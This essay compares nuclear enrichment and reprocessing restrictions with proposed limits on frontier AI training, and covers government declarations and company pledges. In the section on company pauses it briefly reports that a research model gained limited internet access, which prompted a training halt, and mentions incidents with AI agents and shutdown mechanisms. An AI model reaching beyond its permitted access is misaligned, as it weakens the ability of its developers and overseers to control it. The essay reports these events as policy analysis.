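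President Ford announced in October 1976 that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable, and he asked other countries to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. His decision left a nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, unable to operate after its owners had spent more than $200 million on it.

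The United States was giving up real investment, but in a business that already looked less promising than it had a few years before. Scheinman explains that the savings from using plutonium in ordinary reactors had become doubtful, and that engineers had concluded that spent fuel could be disposed of without reprocessing. The country also had plenty of uranium and coal. Japan and much of western Europe had neither, so they would have given up more under the same restriction. Reprocessing made up only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a government worried about its energy supply could pay for it as insurance even if it lost money.

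Japan's case became urgent first. Japan had just finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai, designed to handle about 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and planned to start it in 1977. Most of the fuel came from the United States, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it under an earlier agreement. Japan had ratified the NPT only a year before, partly on the understanding that membership would protect its civilian programme. It could also complain of unequal treatment, because Euratom countries could reprocess American fuel without American consent.

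In September 1977 the two governments agreed to a trial. Japan could run the plant for two years and reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American fuel, about a quarter of the plant's theoretical capacity for that period. Japan also agreed to postpone a separate facility for converting the plutonium into a form suitable for reactor fuel, and to study ways of keeping plutonium mixed with uranium. The United States extended its permission several times, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan long-term advance consent.

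All three industrial motives were present at Tokai, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Japan faced an immediate loss because the plant was already finished. Its planned breeder industry made the loss seem much larger, and Euratom's exemption made it seem unfair. Japan gave way on quantity and timing but kept reprocessing. The United States could have stopped the plant from using American fuel but chose not to, probably because an open break with a major ally would have damaged its own interests too much.

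### The fuel-cycle evaluation and the growth that did not come

Carter also proposed an international study of whether the world could have nuclear power with less risk of spreading weapons. The study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, ran from October 1977 to February 1980, with eight working groups and more than 60 participating countries. The governments agreed beforehand that it would be technical and non-binding. Countries did not have to give anything up to take part, and they could use the study to delay a confrontation, as Japan and the United States had done at Tokai.

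The evaluation did not find a technical solution. According to Scheinman, participants identified several changes to fuels and plants that might hinder theft by a terrorist group, but these would do less against a government, which could reverse them or build a secret plant. Participants largely supported the American view that spent fuel could be disposed of without reprocessing. They also broadly accepted that sensitive materials needed protection beyond ordinary inspections, but not that their own countries should therefore stop producing them.

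The discussions were more useful to the United States on fuel supply. Scheinman reports that participants cared less about getting enrichment technology than about having several independent suppliers in a competitive market, as free as possible from political interference. Some buyers would still want a share in the plant that served them. EURODIF's five members (France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran) had such a share and received enriched uranium in proportion to their investment, but only France held the sensitive technology. Members did not have to renounce national plants, however, so EURODIF is weak evidence that countries would accept a binding restriction in exchange for a share.

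The participants were also planning for a nuclear industry far larger than the one that was built. In the early 1970s, IAEA forecasts for the year 2000 reached several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The evaluation cut this to roughly 850–1,200 gigawatts outside the communist countries. Actual capacity worldwide in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts. Uranium prices, which had passed $40 a pound in the late 1970s, fell by more than half within a decade, and most of the planned breeders were never built.

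The forecasts still affected the negotiations because governments had to decide before anyone knew the forecasts were wrong. A country that expected hundreds of reactors and scarce uranium had good reason to insist on reprocessing. In hindsight, many governments greatly overestimated what they would lose under a restriction. National plans for AI also depend on forecasts.

Some countries overestimated how much enriched uranium they would need. Italy had taken a 23% stake in EURODIF, which obliged it to accept and pay for the same share of the enriched uranium, but its reactor programme fell behind and it could not use the fuel. Some Italian politicians wanted to leave EURODIF. In 1980 the French partner agreed in principle to buy part of Italy's stake, reducing it to 16% and giving France majority control.

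## Nuclear cases since 2003

International talks on limiting enrichment and reprocessing faded in the 1980s and revived after an Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was secretly building enrichment facilities. In 2003 Libya admitted to a weapons programme that had bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Export controls had failed to keep the technology scarce, so the IAEA and several governments looked for ways to persuade countries to do without their own plants, mostly by offering assured supplies of reactor fuel.

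Most of these countries had no plant to close, so if they still refused, the cost of stopping existing work cannot have been the reason. This makes these cases a better test of whether commercial cost explains refusal than the disputes of the 1970s, when Japan and West Germany had finished plants and signed contracts to protect.

### From renunciation to fuel banks

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, proposed that all enrichment and reprocessing take place in plants under multinational control. He later divided this into three steps. Governments would first guarantee fuel supplies, then put all new plants under multilateral control, and finally do the same with existing national plants. Few other fuel-cycle proposals of the period would have required countries that already enriched uranium to give up national control of their plants.

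In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that countries with full-scale, working enrichment or reprocessing plants could keep them, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, would refuse to sell the technology to anyone else. Countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing would get reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price.

An expert group convened by ElBaradei concluded in its 2005 report that a binding rule against national plants would change the scope of Article IV, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to civilian industry (Yudin 2011, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). The group thought many states would accept such a rule only if it applied to all states, including those with nuclear weapons.

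| Proposal | What a country without plants would renounce | What it would get | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElBaradei, 2003 | National plants | Guaranteed fuel and a share in multinational plants | Only the fuel guarantees went ahead |
| Bush, 2004 | Enrichment and reprocessing | Reliable fuel at a reasonable price | Suppliers agreed on export conditions in 2011 instead of a ban |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (US), 2006 | At first, enrichment and reprocessing | Leased fuel, with suppliers taking back the spent fuel | Members signed principles in 2007 that left their rights intact |
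| International Uranium Enrichment Centre, Angarsk (Russia), 2007 | Access to the centre's technology | Guaranteed enriched uranium or a share of the profits | Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined Russia by 2011 |
| Russian fuel reserve, Angarsk, 2010 | Nothing | Fuel if a supplier cut it off for political reasons | Holds 120 tonnes |
| IAEA fuel bank, Kazakhstan, approved 2010 | Nothing | The same, from a stock the IAEA owns | Holds 90 tonnes, delivered in 2019 |

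The demand for renunciation disappeared as governments moved from speeches to working arrangements. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010) reports that by 2010 states broadly agreed that a fuel scheme need not require anyone to give up building plants. The schemes that survived are therefore poor evidence that a promise of fuel can persuade a state to give them up. They show only that governments will accept such a promise when they have to give up nothing in return, and some governments objected even on those terms.

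Bush's proposal may also have made enrichment more attractive, because a government that expects a ban on newcomers has good reason to start before it takes effect. Over the next few years, Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa all considered starting or restarting enrichment, though they had other reasons too, including rising uranium prices.

### Who objected to the fuel banks

Yudin wrote both studies for UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The 2010 study concentrates on the complaints of countries that do not sell fuel services. They feared that the schemes would

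- infringe their right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- deny them advanced technology on the pretext of preventing the spread of weapons;
- create a cartel of suppliers;
- fail to deliver fuel when they needed it.

Almost all the proposals had come from countries that already sold fuel or might soon do so, which made the fear of a cartel more plausible. In June 2009 several members of the IAEA's Board of Governors blocked ElBaradei's request to go ahead with two fuel banks.

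The Board approved the Russian reserve that November by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. The eight opponents had very different nuclear industries.

| Country voting against | Enrichment in 2009 | Power reactors in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Working plant | 2 |
| Pakistan | Working plant, for weapons | 2 |
| Argentina | Idle plant, with plans to revive it | 2 |
| South Africa | Had dismantled its plants and wanted a new one | 2 |
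| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Venezuela | No plant and no firm plan | 0 |

Of the eight objectors, two had a working plant, Argentina had an idle one, South Africa wanted to replace those it had dismantled, and the other four had neither a plant nor a firm plan to build one. Those four also had no power reactor to fuel. The reserve would not have required any of the eight to stop or renounce anything, so accepting it had no immediate commercial cost.

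The objectors could reply that they were voting on where the reserve might lead. ElBaradei had described fuel guarantees as the start of a process that would end with no national plants, so it was reasonable for them to worry about later losing the option of having their own. That option might have had some commercial value for Brazil and Argentina, but it was very remote for Cuba or Malaysia, and a general objection to unequal rules explains their votes better.

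Yudin's 2011 study lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Venezuela among the countries that had refused to sign or bring into force the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The protocol does not close any plants either. These four countries, half of those that voted against the reserve, were also resisting a second measure that would have cost their industries very little.

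The IAEA Board approved the agency's own fuel bank by a wider margin in December 2010, with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. The IAEA would own the fuel, and the resolution stated that members kept the right to build their own plants. Those changes probably softened the opposition, but the vote exaggerates the shift because Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Of the five opponents still on it, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained and Pakistan was absent.

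UNIDIR also surveyed governments in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia through their diplomatic missions in Geneva. The questionnaire covered 18 proposals, ranging from fuel reserves and supplier guarantees to regional enrichment plants, fuel leasing, shared storage of spent fuel and the conversion of every sensitive plant to multilateral control. The design was sensible because it separated offers that required no sacrifice from those that would have ended national ownership. But some governments did not respond, and those that did were stating a diplomatic position instead of making a choice with consequences. The survey also does little to explain the 2009 vote, since Malaysia was the only one of the eight opponents in the region.

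Yudin concludes more broadly that most states were satisfied with the existing fuel market and had a more pressing problem with spent fuel, which few of the proposals addressed. If so, the suppliers were offering insurance against a danger that most customers did not worry about. An offer to take back spent fuel might have been worth more to them, though harder for suppliers to make, because few voters want another country's nuclear waste.

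### A national plant compared with bought fuel

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel contains 4.5% uranium-235 and the plant leaves 0.25% in the waste, each kilogram takes 6.9 SWU, so the reactor needs about 137,000 SWU a year. Running 90% of the time, it produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours. At $200 per SWU, close to the price in 2025, enrichment therefore costs

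137,000 × $200 ÷ 7,900,000 ≈ $3.50 per megawatt-hour

If nuclear electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour, enrichment makes up about 4% of it. The next table applies the same figures to four countries.

| Country | Reactors using enriched fuel | Enrichment needed per year | Yearly cost at $200 per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1 GW | 0.14 million SWU | $27 million |
| Saudi Arabia (planned) | 2.8 GW | 0.38 million SWU | $77 million |
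| United Arab Emirates | 5.6 GW | 0.77 million SWU | $150 million |
| South Korea | About 24 GW | 3.3 million SWU | $660 million |

A national plant would replace these bills. The established suppliers build on a much larger scale than most of these countries need. For example, the French company Orano decided in 2023 to spend €1.7 billion on an extension that will add 2.5 million SWU a year. Saudi Arabia's two planned reactors would use about 15% of that. Yudin points out that a newcomer would also start several decades behind the best technology and most likely be unable to compete on the world market. Brazil's experience supports this. Its commercial plant opened in 2006 and sixteen years later could still meet only about 70% of the needs of the smaller of the country's two reactors.

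If a Saudi plant produced enrichment at three times the market price, it would cost an extra $154 million a year, or about $7 per megawatt-hour, and the government would save money by renouncing it. For a newcomer with a few reactors, the option to enrich therefore probably has negative commercial value, unless uranium services become far more expensive or the country can export at a profit.

Governments usually defend such plants as insurance against a fuel cut-off. A year without fuel would cost Saudi Arabia electricity worth about $1.8 billion, so insurance could be worth paying for, but a stockpile is much cheaper than a plant. With uranium at around $80 a pound, a year's supply of enriched uranium for both reactors would cost roughly $200 million, and the interest on that at 5% is $10 million a year. A plant protects the country better only in an embargo that outlasts the stockpile,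 and it would still need a supply of uranium.

South Korea's reactors, by contrast, need more enrichment than Orano's whole extension will produce, so a South Korean plant could reach an efficient size without exporting. South Korea would still have to buy or develop good centrifuges. Commercial cost might therefore explain its position, but it does not explain why countries with one or two reactors, or none, have resisted so firmly.

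### Why the Emirates agreed

The United Arab Emirates' 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States prohibits enrichment and reprocessing on Emirati territory. The country also accepted the Additional Protocol, and Americans call this combination the "gold standard". American companies cannot export reactors or major components to a country without a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act.

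The renunciation was easier to accept because the Emirates had no plant and had already announced in 2008, as its own policy, that it would not build one, so the agreement did not look like a foreign demand. The terms also helped. The Emirates can send spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing, and if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms, it can ask for consultations on amending its own.

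The Emirates benefited quickly from the agreement. It took effect on 17 December 2009, and ten days later the country awarded a South Korean group a contract worth about $20 billion for four reactors. The country then signed about $3 billion in fuel contracts with six companies from several countries, covering up to 450 million megawatt-hours of electricity. That is less than $7 per megawatt-hour for uranium and all the processing, including enrichment. By September 2024 all four reactors were in commercial operation.

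The United States hoped other countries would follow, but few did. Taiwan, which depends heavily on American protection, accepted the same ban in an agreement that took effect in 2014. Jordan refused, although it had no enrichment plant and no power reactor. The Emirati terms may have been generous enough for a government that wanted electricity soon and had little interest in a weapons option, but not for its neighbours.

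### Saudi Arabia's agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement with the United States in July 2026, after more than a decade of negotiations. Earlier talks had stalled because it refused to accept the Additional Protocol or forgo enrichment, and it signed without doing either. Sharp (2026), in *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance*, attributes the lack of an enrichment ban to Saudi insistence.

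The agreement gives Saudi Arabia a route to an enrichment plant. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes these terms, the two governments will begin with a two-year study of enrichment and conversion. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium to 5%, and a further study could raise the limit to 20%. The United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", without giving Saudi Arabia access to the centrifuges. It has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in this form.

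If the study finds that an enrichment plant makes no commercial sense, the restriction may only be temporary. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia would then be free to enrich after ten years, alone or with another partner. Outsiders cannot check this because two side letters remain confidential.

The commercial case already looks weak. The Saudi energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom wanted the entire fuel cycle, both for its own fuel and for export, but a joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency publication described mining the known Saudi ore as "severely uneconomic". The evidence of a security motive is much more direct. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia did not want a bomb but would develop one as soon as possible if Iran did. An enrichment plant would shorten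 the time needed to build one.

Washington had commercial reasons to give way. The US Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". American officials also worried that Russia or China would supply the kingdom if the United States did not. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since both countries belong to the suppliers' group and Russia makes money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds. Whether or not the threat was realistic, it gave Saudi Arabia bargaining power that many smaller customers lack.

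The day after the announcement, President Trump wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. The deal's text contains no such condition, and he sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that the deal would probably come into force later that month. White House officials still insisted that Saudi Arabia join the accords, and the Democrats, who had won both chambers in November, could make the deal hard to carry out.

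The Saudi terms also weaken the Emirati precedent. Members of Congress from both parties had wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the same terms as the Emirates, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The Emirates now appears to have grounds to request consultations under its equal-terms clause. Other countries considering a similar renunciation can also see that Saudi Arabia held out longer than the Emirates and got more.

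### South Korea and Iran

South Korea has a large civilian nuclear industry, but its agreement with the United States bars it from enriching uranium without American consent. The current version allows enrichment below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. In November 2025 the United States backed a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing, in a joint statement that also covered nuclear-powered submarines, tariffs and $350 billion of South Korean investment.

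Formal talks opened on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*) but soon stopped. In November, Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, found no real progress on security cooperation since that first meeting. The commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding up the talks. The $350 billion investment does not measure what enrichment is worth to South Korea, because it also paid for lower tariffs and military cooperation.

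The economic argument is at least plausible. South Korea operates 26 reactors, imports all their fuel and also exports reactors, and foreign governments may prefer a seller that can provide fuel too. The United States has a competing interest, because it would lose a potential customer for its own enrichment services if South Korea enriched its own uranium. A US official said in Seoul that Washington had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

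Yet the public case in South Korea relies at least as much on equal treatment. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), an editorial published four days after the Saudi announcement, argues that a treaty ally with a strong inspection record should not face tighter limits than Saudi Arabia. It also reports that the government wants terms like Japan's, which do not require case-by-case American approval. This is one newspaper's opinion, but any South Korean negotiator could have made the same comparison, which does not depend on the price of fuel.

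Security is harder to assess. President Lee Jae Myung has rejected an independent nuclear arsenal as irresponsible. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and a domestic enrichment plant would make it easier for a later South Korean president to build them too. The plant could also supply fuel for military submarines. South Korea could have all three motives at once, and its policy so far does not show which matters most.

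The commercial explanation is weakest for Iran. Its single large power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. The 2015 nuclear agreement left Iran with about 5,000 older centrifuges for enrichment, each producing roughly one SWU a year. Together they could have supplied less than a twentieth of Bushehr's needs. After the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, which no power reactor uses. Sanctions over the programme have cost Iran far more than it could have saved on fuel.

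Iran has reason to distrust fuel promises. It had invested in EURODIF, the French-led enrichment company, but received no enriched uranium after its 1979 revolution. In 2005 Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Distrust can explain why Iran wanted some domestic supply, but not why it produced highly enriched uranium, for which it had little civilian need.

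Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, but in July 2026 the Trump administration was still pressing Iran to surrender its enriched uranium, according to de Guzman (2026) in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*. Davenport recounts a warning from Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, that the Saudi deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. It is awkward for the United States to ask Iran to renounce enrichment while offering Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rival, a way to get it.

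### Which motive fits best

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both rich Gulf monarchies that had no enrichment plant and wanted American cooperation, but only the Emirates agreed to a ban on enrichment. The Emirates' four reactors need twice as much enrichment as the two Saudi Arabia plans, so by size alone the Emirates had more commercial reason to refuse. Saudi leaders' open interest in matching Iran explains their different decisions better than fuel costs do. Bargaining power may also explain some of the difference, because the American government of 2026 wanted a deal more than a ban.

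Security hedging also fits Iran and Pakistan well, but it does not explain the votes of Malaysia or Cuba well, since neither showed signs of wanting a bomb. Equal treatment fits those votes better, but its influence is hard to judge because states invoke it in almost every dispute. A government that secretly wants a weapons option will also talk about equal rights, since this is the most respectable argument available. The influence of prestige is hard to judge too. Brazil and Iran have both celebrated enrichment as a national achievement, but neither has had to choose between the prestige and the other uses of enrichment.

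An offer to put every country's plants under multinational control could have separated these motives. Countries that objected only to discrimination should have accepted it, while those that wanted a weapons option should still have refused. This was the last of ElBaradei's steps, and nobody tried it. Yudin reports that no country with the technology showed any inclination to seriously discuss converting its own plants. Opponents raised practical questions, such as who would buy out the shareholders and at what price. The complaint about unequal treatment was never properly tested because the suppliers were unwilling to give up anything themselves.

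### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases show that governments may refuse a limit that would cost them almost nothing commercially. Few of these governments faced a large commercial cost, so the cases don't show that such costs are unimportant. An AI agreement would add a large commercial cost to the motives for refusal already present in the nuclear disputes. The nuclear record is therefore more likely to understate resistance to such an agreement than to overstate it.

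A reactor works equally well on bought fuel, and enrichment makes up around 4% of the cost of its electricity, so the Emirates could renounce enrichment and still sell all the electricity it had planned. Frontier training produces the models that AI companies sell, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent ones. A company that renounced frontier training would therefore have to keep selling its old models.

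The comparison is closer for countries without a frontier programme. Many of them mainly want to use AI, as the Emirates mainly wanted electricity, and could do so with models others trained. Stored models are in one respect a better guarantee than stored fuel, because they don't run out with use. But a government that wants AI for its army or intelligence services may value the option to train its own for the same reasons Saudi Arabia values enrichment.

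The nuclear record is least useful for judging how an agreement would affect the countries that would lose most. Almost every fuel-cycle proposal left existing plants with their owners, whereas most AI proposals would require the United States and China to stop work they are already doing. The closest nuclear equivalent is ElBaradei's proposed conversion of existing plants, which their owners never seriously considered. An AI agreement that exempted existing models would resemble Bush's 2004 division, and governments that objected to that would probably object again.

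Some critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI is too general-purpose. Enriched uranium has a few uses, mainly in reactors, ships, research and weapons, while the same AI model can write software, help a doctor and plan a cyberattack. These critics argue that limiting AI would be more like limiting electricity or computing than limiting enrichment, because it would affect almost every industry and no international body could separate the dangerous uses from the others.

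Supporters of a reserved tier can reply that they would not limit AI in general. Nuclear technology also has many uses, in medicine, farming and power generation, yet governments singled out two steps that can produce bomb material. A compute threshold would similarly single out large training runs and leave people free to use existing models. An inspector would need to know only how large a run was.

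This reply is convincing about inspection but less so about what states and companies would give up. Hospitals can use radioactive tracers whether or not their country enriches uranium, but a hospital that wants a better general-purpose AI model needs somebody to train one. An international body that trained models and shared them would bring AI closer to the nuclear case, if governments trusted it more than many of them trusted the fuel suppliers.

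## How governments and companies have responded to proposed AI limits

Nobody has yet offered a government or company a concrete reserved tier of AI. The nuclear cases include answers to specific demands, but for AI we have to infer whether governments and companies would accept a reserved tier from their responses to milder limits. Many of these responses are speeches and declarations, which require little sacrifice. Actions that require more, such as halting a training run, restricting exports or spending money to fight a bill, are better evidence.

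### Washington's two objections

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump said the next day that guardrails were possible, but *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

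Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for not wanting to cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

By November, Trump sounded more flexible. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position". He added that China was not limiting its own developers in this way.

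Trump made two different objections. If he worries that American limits would let China overtake, a treaty binding both countries could satisfy him, provided the monitoring worked. If he thinks the leading country has nothing to gain from cooperating, a treaty would not help, because China could keep improving until it reached the ceiling while American companies could not advance. Exempting existing models would preserve some of the American lead, but the gap would probably still narrow.

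Trump spoke against AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would control and stifle AI. Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), uses "globalist" instead of "robust". If he opposed only globalist regulation, he could still sign a strict American law, but neither version leaves much room for an international body that controls frontier training. IANS notes that he did not announce an executive action or name a rule he would withdraw.

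The American government has taken binding steps, but they restrict other countries' access. Shortly before the summit, it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote use of advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). This resembles Bush's 2004 fuel-cycle proposal, which would have kept a technology from newcomers while letting countries that already had it continue using it. The licensing order of June 2026 did more harm at home, leading Anthropic to switch off its best models for every customer. Washington was evidently willing to hurt a leading American company when it saw a security reason, so commercial losses alone probably wouldn't decide whether it accepts a treaty.

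### The talks in Shenzhen

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to halt any AI development. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

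Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails but did not say what these were. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one example on television, which was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

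Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions plans for an "action plan" on strategic stability between China and the United States. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China called for keeping AI "always under human control" in its account of the talks.

A rule about military decisions would limit how armed forces use AI, but it would not stop anyone from training a model. How much the principle of human control would reserve depends on whether developers had to prove control or only promise it. A promise would change nothing, but requiring proof before a large run might forbid most frontier training, since nobody knows how to prove control.

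Chinese leaders have not publicly refused a reserved tier. Xi has called for cooperation on safety, which is easy for a country that is behind and would have less current work to stop than the United States. He may be sincerely worried about the risks, but a government that only wanted to slow its rival could say the same things. At the APEC meeting, Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged wider adoption, which suggests Beijing would want to protect its industry in any agreement.

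### Three declarations

Other governments have gone further in their public statements. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Most of it concerns testing, common standards and incident reports. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

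This is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a limit, but exceeding it would only lead to a meeting. The signatories include the United Arab Emirates, which plans to have enough hardware for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and South Africa, which voted against the Russian fuel reserve in 2009. Their support for exploring an institution is little guide to whether they would let it stop them from training a model.

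The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its list of supporters changed, so the count depends on the source. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four people from civil society. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Its nine companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

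Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, together had just under half of the five largest developers' computing capacity.

Developers who signed Macron's Paris Call promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They did not say what would require them to use these mechanisms. The text has no compute threshold, deadline or penalty, and developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call also leaves safety standards to national authorities, so no signatory gave up control over its own rules.

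The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas where signatories want quick results, but the Canadian text omits it. A reserved tier could not work without verification, so this difference is a small sign of how far the talks still have to go.

Britain's plan is the most recent. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that countries should "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

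- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

Burnham warned in particular about AI that improves itself without human direction. The four guardrails do not include a ban on developing such systems, though a ban would reserve an activity that Anthropic considers central to its future. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. A standard that required more control than any developer could demonstrate might be a ban in practice.

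| Position | Backers | Closest it comes to a limit | Reason given for not going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's statements, September–November | United States | Unspecified guardrails | Rivalry with China; fear of stifling AI |
| Shenzhen talks | United States and China | Humans involved in military decisions | None stated jointly |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission president | A meeting when models cross a capability threshold | None, though it asks that access to AI not become more unequal |
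| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Mechanisms for shutting models down | None, though national authorities keep control of standards |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | A principle that humans keep control | None so far |

None of the proposed limits in the table would reserve an activity. Rivalry is the only reason a government has plainly stated for holding back. Concerns about sovereignty appear mainly in how the texts are drafted. Objections about cost are limited to a general wish to protect innovation, with no estimate of what a limit would take away. Governments may be keeping stronger objections to themselves until someone proposes a limit that would affect them, as many did with the nuclear fuel schemes.

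### Company pauses and pledges

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this promise in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, saw little benefit in stopping alone while competitors advanced rapidly. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

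Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that reasoning. Offering a joint pause is also much easier than pausing alone, because the company making the offer gives up nothing unless its rivals accept. The best evidence that Anthropic means it would be a detailed proposal listing the work it would stop, the rivals that had to join and the inspections it would allow.

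OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

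OpenAI does not seem to have published what the halt cost, but its compute budget allows a rough estimate. Greg Brockman testified to compute spending of $50 billion a year, which is $137 million a day, or $1.5 billion over the eleven days. If half of that was for research, the halt could have idled at most about $750 million of computing. If it affected only final training runs, and these take a tenth of the research budget, the figure falls to $75 million. Idle chips probably cost OpenAI less than the upper figure, because it could have moved some of them to smaller experiments or to serving customers. The delay to its next model might have cost more, but outsiders can't estimate that reliably.

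OpenAI's halt shows that a leading company can stop its largest projects at short notice and accept a loss of this size. It is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a reserved tier, because the company chose when to stop and restart, and it kept all its products. A five-year ban would last about 166 times as long, and somebody else would decide when it ended.

Outside groups also doubt that voluntary steps are enough. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the US Senate about the summer's incidents with AI agents. The coalition acknowledged the companies' recent voluntary agreements on transparency but asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). It did not ask for a ceiling on training, so its proposals would leave frontier development open to any company that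 met the standards.

### What binds companies besides lost profit

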